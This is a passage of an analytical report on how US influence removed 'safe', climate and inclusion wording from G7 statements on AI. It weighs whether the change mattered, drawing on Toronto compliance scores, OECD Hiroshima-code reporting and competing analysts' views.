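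| Safety | Le Hénanff on the proposed testing group, November 2026 | White House official on the same proposal; report of a demand about existential risk in Paris | Kananaskis draft, already without "safe" | Timing after Vance's speech |

The evidence of American influence is strongest on the environment. A named minister described the disagreement, her ministry identified the words that caused it, and the final text is weaker in the way they described. American negotiators largely got what they demanded in 2026, but they mostly prevented new commitments, because earlier G7 texts on AI had contained little about climate. No one has described the talks on this subject at Kananaskis. Carney, the host, was willing to use the term "climate change" and described it as a source of international shocks at his closing press conference there.

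No direct witness has described how inclusion language was handled in any G7 negotiation on AI, but the case for American influence is fairly strong because there is no good rival explanation. Canada, France and other G7 members had accepted "inclusive" and "gender equality" in Paris four months before Kananaskis, and Canada kept using "inclusive" in documents it wrote alone. The United States was the only G7 government campaigning against such language. It is unknown whether American diplomats asked for the change, and after what happened at NATO it is easy to believe they did not have to.

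The United States seems not to have objected to every mention of gender. EFE reported that Le Hénanff listed equality between men and women among the commitments on protecting children online in May 2026. The ministers' declaration recognised that some online harms may disproportionately affect girls and young women, and that others may affect boys and young men. The mention of boys and young men could have been negotiated for balance or included simply because it is accurate.

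The case is weakest on the word "safe". American policy was probably the main reason the word was dropped at Kananaskis, given the timing and other governments' continued use of it elsewhere. But nobody has described an American request to remove it, and Canada did not restore it in its own summary of the summit, which did include "climate" and "inclusive". That suggests Canadian officials either expected more trouble over "safe" than the recorded American complaints would justify, or did not much mind losing it.

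The better-documented American refusal of autumn 2026 is little help here, because that dispute was over a new testing group.

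## Whether the wording matters: commitment counts, compliance and the dispute among analysts

Washington may have removed "safe" from the G7's description of AI, but the change would matter only if governments or companies then behaved differently. Researchers in Toronto count G7 leaders' promises and score whether they keep them, and the OECD publishes the reports that companies file under the Hiroshima code. Analysts have argued about the wording change since early 2025, mostly without using either source.

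### How the Toronto researchers count

The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group has scored compliance with summit promises every year since 1996. Its rules appear in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Under these rules, a commitment is a collective promise of future action that binds the members politically and is specific enough to measure.

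Whether a statement counts as a commitment usually depends on its verb. "We will", "we commit" and "we intend" count, while "we welcome", "we note" and "we recognize the importance" do not. Analysts also generally split a sentence into separate commitments where "and" joins two different aims. At Charlevoix in 2018, the leaders promised in one sentence to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalized individuals in developing AI, and the analysts counted three commitments.

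These rules inflate the total for Kananaskis. Nearly half of the AI commitments in the group's list come from the annexed Roadmap on small firms, which consists mostly of intentions. An intention to arrange talent exchanges counts as much as a promise to protect privacy.

### Fewer promises about risk

According to Kirton, the leaders made 24 commitments on AI at Charlevoix, and 21 of them (88%) dealt with risks. At Kananaskis they made 47, and only eight (17%) recognised any risk.

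Kirton also once gives the Kananaskis total as 49. That is almost certainly a slip, because eight out of 49 would be 16%, and Kirton's tables give 47. The list has 48 numbered entries, one of which applies only to Canada. The Charlevoix total is similarly uncertain. Kirton's list has 23 entries, and Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, also counts 23. These discrepancies change the shares by at most about four percentage points.

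The definition of risk matters more. Kirton shows which commitments count as risk for 2025 but not for 2018. At most three of the 24 Charlevoix commitments fell outside the category, so Kirton must have counted several promises about training workers or involving women as risk commitments. The coding for 2025 looks stricter because it leaves out the promise to raise awareness of the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire about managing risk. An equally broad definition in both years would have produced a smaller fall.

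Counting words requires less judgement, though it misses commitments that deal with a danger without naming it. The last column of the table shows how many commitments in Kirton's list apply "safe", "safety" or "risk" to AI.

| Summit | AI commitments listed | About risk, according to Kirton | Marked as gender-related | Use "safe", "safety" or "risk" about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 23 | 21 | 8 | 3 |
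| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | Not given | 1 | 7 |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 47 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The 2024 Apulia summit is a better baseline than the 2018 Charlevoix summit for judging the second Trump administration, because Trump was in office for both summits that Kirton compares. Safety wording was more common in the 2024 commitments than in the 2018 ones, then nearly vanished in 2025, although the number of commitments almost doubled. That looks like a sudden change rather than a gradual loss of interest.

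Kirton's count of gender commitments had already fallen from eight to one by the 2024 Apulia summit, before Trump returned to office. His campaign against the word "gender" therefore does not appear to explain the drop.

### What a compliance score of 91% means

According to Kirton, compliance with the Kananaskis commitments on AI, quantum technology and digital matters averaged 91%, and the United States scored 84%. These figures evidently come from the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026), which covers members' actions from 18 June 2025 to 1 June 2026.

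Analysts give each member +1 for keeping a commitment, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. To turn an average into a percentage, they add one and divide by two, so partial compliance on every commitment scores 50%. On the six digital commitments, the United States received four scores of +1 and two of 0, for an average of 0.67. That converts to 83%, one point below Kirton's figure.

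One partial score was for continuing to fund AI adoption by small firms, the main theme of the Kananaskis statement. The other was for training people, including women, for jobs in quantum technology.

The scale can register failure. The United States scored −1 on both peace in the Middle East and pressure against Russia, and it averaged 73% across all subjects, the same as France. The members together scored only 31% on a promised roadmap for critical minerals.

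The larger problem is selection, because Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen assessed only 20 of the summit's 148 commitments. Six of the 20 were digital, and three of those concerned quantum technology. The score for AI therefore rests on three commitments out of 47: to close digital divides, to keep funding adoption by small firms, and to use AI in energy systems. Members averaged 90% on these three.

None of the eight commitments that Kirton marked as recognising risk was in the sample, so the 91% figure does not measure whether governments kept their promises on AI's dangers.

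Earlier scores have the same gap. Kirton's average of 92% for AI commitments since 2018 rests on four promises, about retraining workers, sharing research, rallying partners around a human-centric approach, and starting the Hiroshima process. None required anyone to make an AI system safer. Scott puts compliance with the 2024 digital commitments at 94%, close to the figure for 2025. The loss of "safe" therefore had no visible effect on these scores, but none would be expected with such samples.

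Easy promises also get high compliance scores. A government that already funds AI programmes for small firms can keep a promise to "sustain" them by changing nothing. Every member received full marks for promoting investment in quantum technology, and it is hard to imagine any G7 government stopping. The analysts do not require proof that the summit caused the action, and under the manual even a government that fulfils a commitment "by chance" can be compliant.

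The manual contains a test of whether weakly worded commitments score better than firmly worded ones, and Kirton reports that they score worse. In the interim results for Kananaskis, compliance averaged 78% for firm commitments and 35% for weak ones. But Kirton had halved the weak commitments' scores to penalize their lack of ambition. Without the penalty they averaged 70%, only 8 points below the firm ones. The test also classifies commitments by the strength of the verb, not the difficulty of the task. "Promote" counts as a firm verb, so the promise on quantum investment was classed as ambitious.

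Counting commitments can also miss promises that matter. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counts ten AI commitments at Evian, all on protecting minors, and says the leaders did not reaffirm the previous year's 70 on AI and quantum technology. He leaves out the request about frontier models in the statement on economic growth, probably because he did not count that statement under AI. Yet Bitter, who writes for the same research group, treats the request as real cooperation, and it led to the finance ministers' plan to simulate cyberattacks.

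### Which companies report under the Hiroshima code

The OECD opened the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code on 7 February 2025, four days before Vance's speech in Paris. Thirteen companies had promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Six were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. All thirteen filed reports that year, although Amazon waited until October. The new American policy may have discouraged other companies from reporting on risk, but it did not stop these thirteen.

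The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and the OECD had published another 35 in 2026 by late November. Seven reports in each round were American. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce filed in both rounds, as did a company whose name is missing from the list. That company is almost certainly Google, which does not otherwise appear on the list but which the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names among the first organisations to report.

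Amazon had not filed again, although it was one of more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to do so. Two small American organisations, Felaris Global and SUHUL, reported for the first time. Meta and xAI, which both develop advanced models, have never filed a report.

The growth came from France, which had no participating organisations in the first round and ten in 2026, when it held the G7 presidency. According to the OECD (2026), a simpler version of the framework, designed partly for small firms, launched in Paris the day before the G7 digital ministers met. The French government's enthusiasm seems to have affected participation more than Washington's lack of interest.

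A report to the OECD on the G7 code of conduct is weak evidence of safety, because the OECD publishes the answers without checking them and does not certify that anyone follows the code. The questionnaire covers how a company identifies risks, protects information and supports AI safety research, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The participants include a Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator.

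The OECD's analysis of the first round found that many organisations were using more sophisticated methods to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing, according to the press release *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, published by EACCNY. That finding depends on what the organisations chose to disclose.

The OECD's description of the framework did change. In February 2025 its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said companies could use it to demonstrate their focus on "safety, accountability, and transparency", according to ITEdgeNews' *OECD launches global framework to monitor application of G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. When the OECD introduced the new version, its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, used nearly the same sentence with "security" in place of "safety". Masaki also said the framework would contribute to "the adoption of AI", according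 to IT-Online, whereas Cormann had spoken of responsible development.

Member governments do not normally negotiate press release quotations, so officials who were free to use other words may have picked up the G7's vocabulary. The new version still follows the 2023 code, however, and the companies kept reporting.

### The case that governments are retreating

Kraus concedes that less talk of safety has advantages. It may help useful technology spread and democracies keep up with China. Waiting to regulate also lets governments write rules that fit later systems. For instance, a law that requires one round of tests before release assumes that a model stops learning at that point, which may not remain true.

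Kraus worries mainly about a lack of preparation. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments cannot reliably verify that a rival is keeping an AI agreement. Countries with different interests can take years to negotiate one. If they start only after a disaster, they will have to improvise without institutions or trust.

Afek Shamir and Paul Khullar, analysts at RAND Europe, argue in Tech Policy Press that the G7 in particular should act because its members largely control the AI supply chain and already cooperate on security. A model trained in one country can be deployed in another and cause damage in a third, so no member can manage the danger alone. They propose joint research on evaluating models, coordinated disclosure by companies and shared intelligence about AI-enabled attacks, and argue that members could do all this without losing their competitive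 advantage.

There was arguably little to retreat from, because the Hiroshima code was voluntary and no G7 text has ever stopped a company from releasing a model. Kraus also lists work that continued in 2025, including joint testing by several AI safety institutes and new standards on red-teaming, but calls such examples "increasingly the exception".

Events since then support each side in part. In May 2026 the G7 ministers agreed, without calling for "safe" AI, to discuss making risk assessments more comparable. This is close to what Shamir and Khullar wanted. But France could not set up its proposed G7 testing group that autumn because the United States would not join, so the members still lack a shared institution. Together, these events support Kraus's concern about preparation more than they support concern about vocabulary.

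Kraus does not blame Washington for all of this. In late 2023, while Biden was president, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, though it had proposed extending the Act to such models eighteen months earlier. Kraus connects the reversal to the rise of Mistral, a French AI company co-founded in 2023 by a former minister under Macron.

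### The case that governments are correcting a mistake

The R Street Institute criticized the earlier summits as pessimistic and accused "anti-innovation interest groups" of using them to try to slow or pause AI development. It also argued that years of precautionary regulation had left Europe without leading technology companies, and that authoritarian states would fill the gap if Western firms slowed down.

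Richards, of the US Chamber of Commerce, is more moderate and wants a "risk-based approach" to new AI rules that relies mainly on existing law. On this account, AI has dangers, but governments focused on them so much that they neglected what is lost by not using the technology. Kirton's figure of 88% for Charlevoix seems to confirm that the G7's agenda was lopsided.

By 2024 the G7 texts no longer fitted that description. Only seven of the 25 AI commitments at Apulia mentioned safety or risk. In 2025 the leaders could have promised more on adoption and still kept the word "safe", as G7 ministers had done in 2024. Supporters of the change can argue that official vocabulary spreads, so texts that dwell on danger encourage strict laws, but neither R Street nor Richards gives an example of a G7 phrase that led to a harmful rule.

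Richards's examples are European technology regulations and proposed laws in Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia. Changing the wording of a G7 statement does not remove any of them. There is also no good evidence yet that the new wording has sped up adoption. The United States received only a partial score on small firms, although its officials had championed the new emphasis.

### The case that the words hardly matter

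Few analysts argue at length that both camps overrate summit texts, but both camps supply evidence that they do. Richards worries about state legislatures, and Kraus reports that American states kept passing AI laws in 2025, which companies have to obey. These include 18 laws in California, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and a Utah law on mental health chatbots.

Kirton notes that Google promised in July 2025, a month after the Kananaskis summit, to adopt the EU's code of practice, which is meant to help companies comply with the binding AI Act. The US order of June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide, a far more direct effect than any G7 text on AI has had.

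Company practice has also shaped the texts. Kraus quotes Ben Buchanan, an adviser on AI in Biden's White House, as saying that the Hiroshima code was "built heavily upon" promises that leading companies had already made to the administration. If the G7 mostly writes down what companies have agreed to do, deleting a word from its texts should change little.

The best objection is that agreed wording can create routines that outlast the governments that wrote it. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor the 2023 code, and the resulting framework opened after Trump returned to office. Five of the six American companies that promised to take part filed again in 2026.

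A sceptic can answer that these companies might have published much the same information anyway, and that Meta and xAI have faced no obvious consequences for staying out. Both points are fair, but without the framework the reports would not share a format that lets outsiders compare them.

The framework exists because the leaders gave an organisation a task. The word "safe" did not assign work to anyone, so by that standard the most important loss at Kananaskis was the Apulia promise of closer coordination between the members' AI institutes, which already had staff who could test models together.
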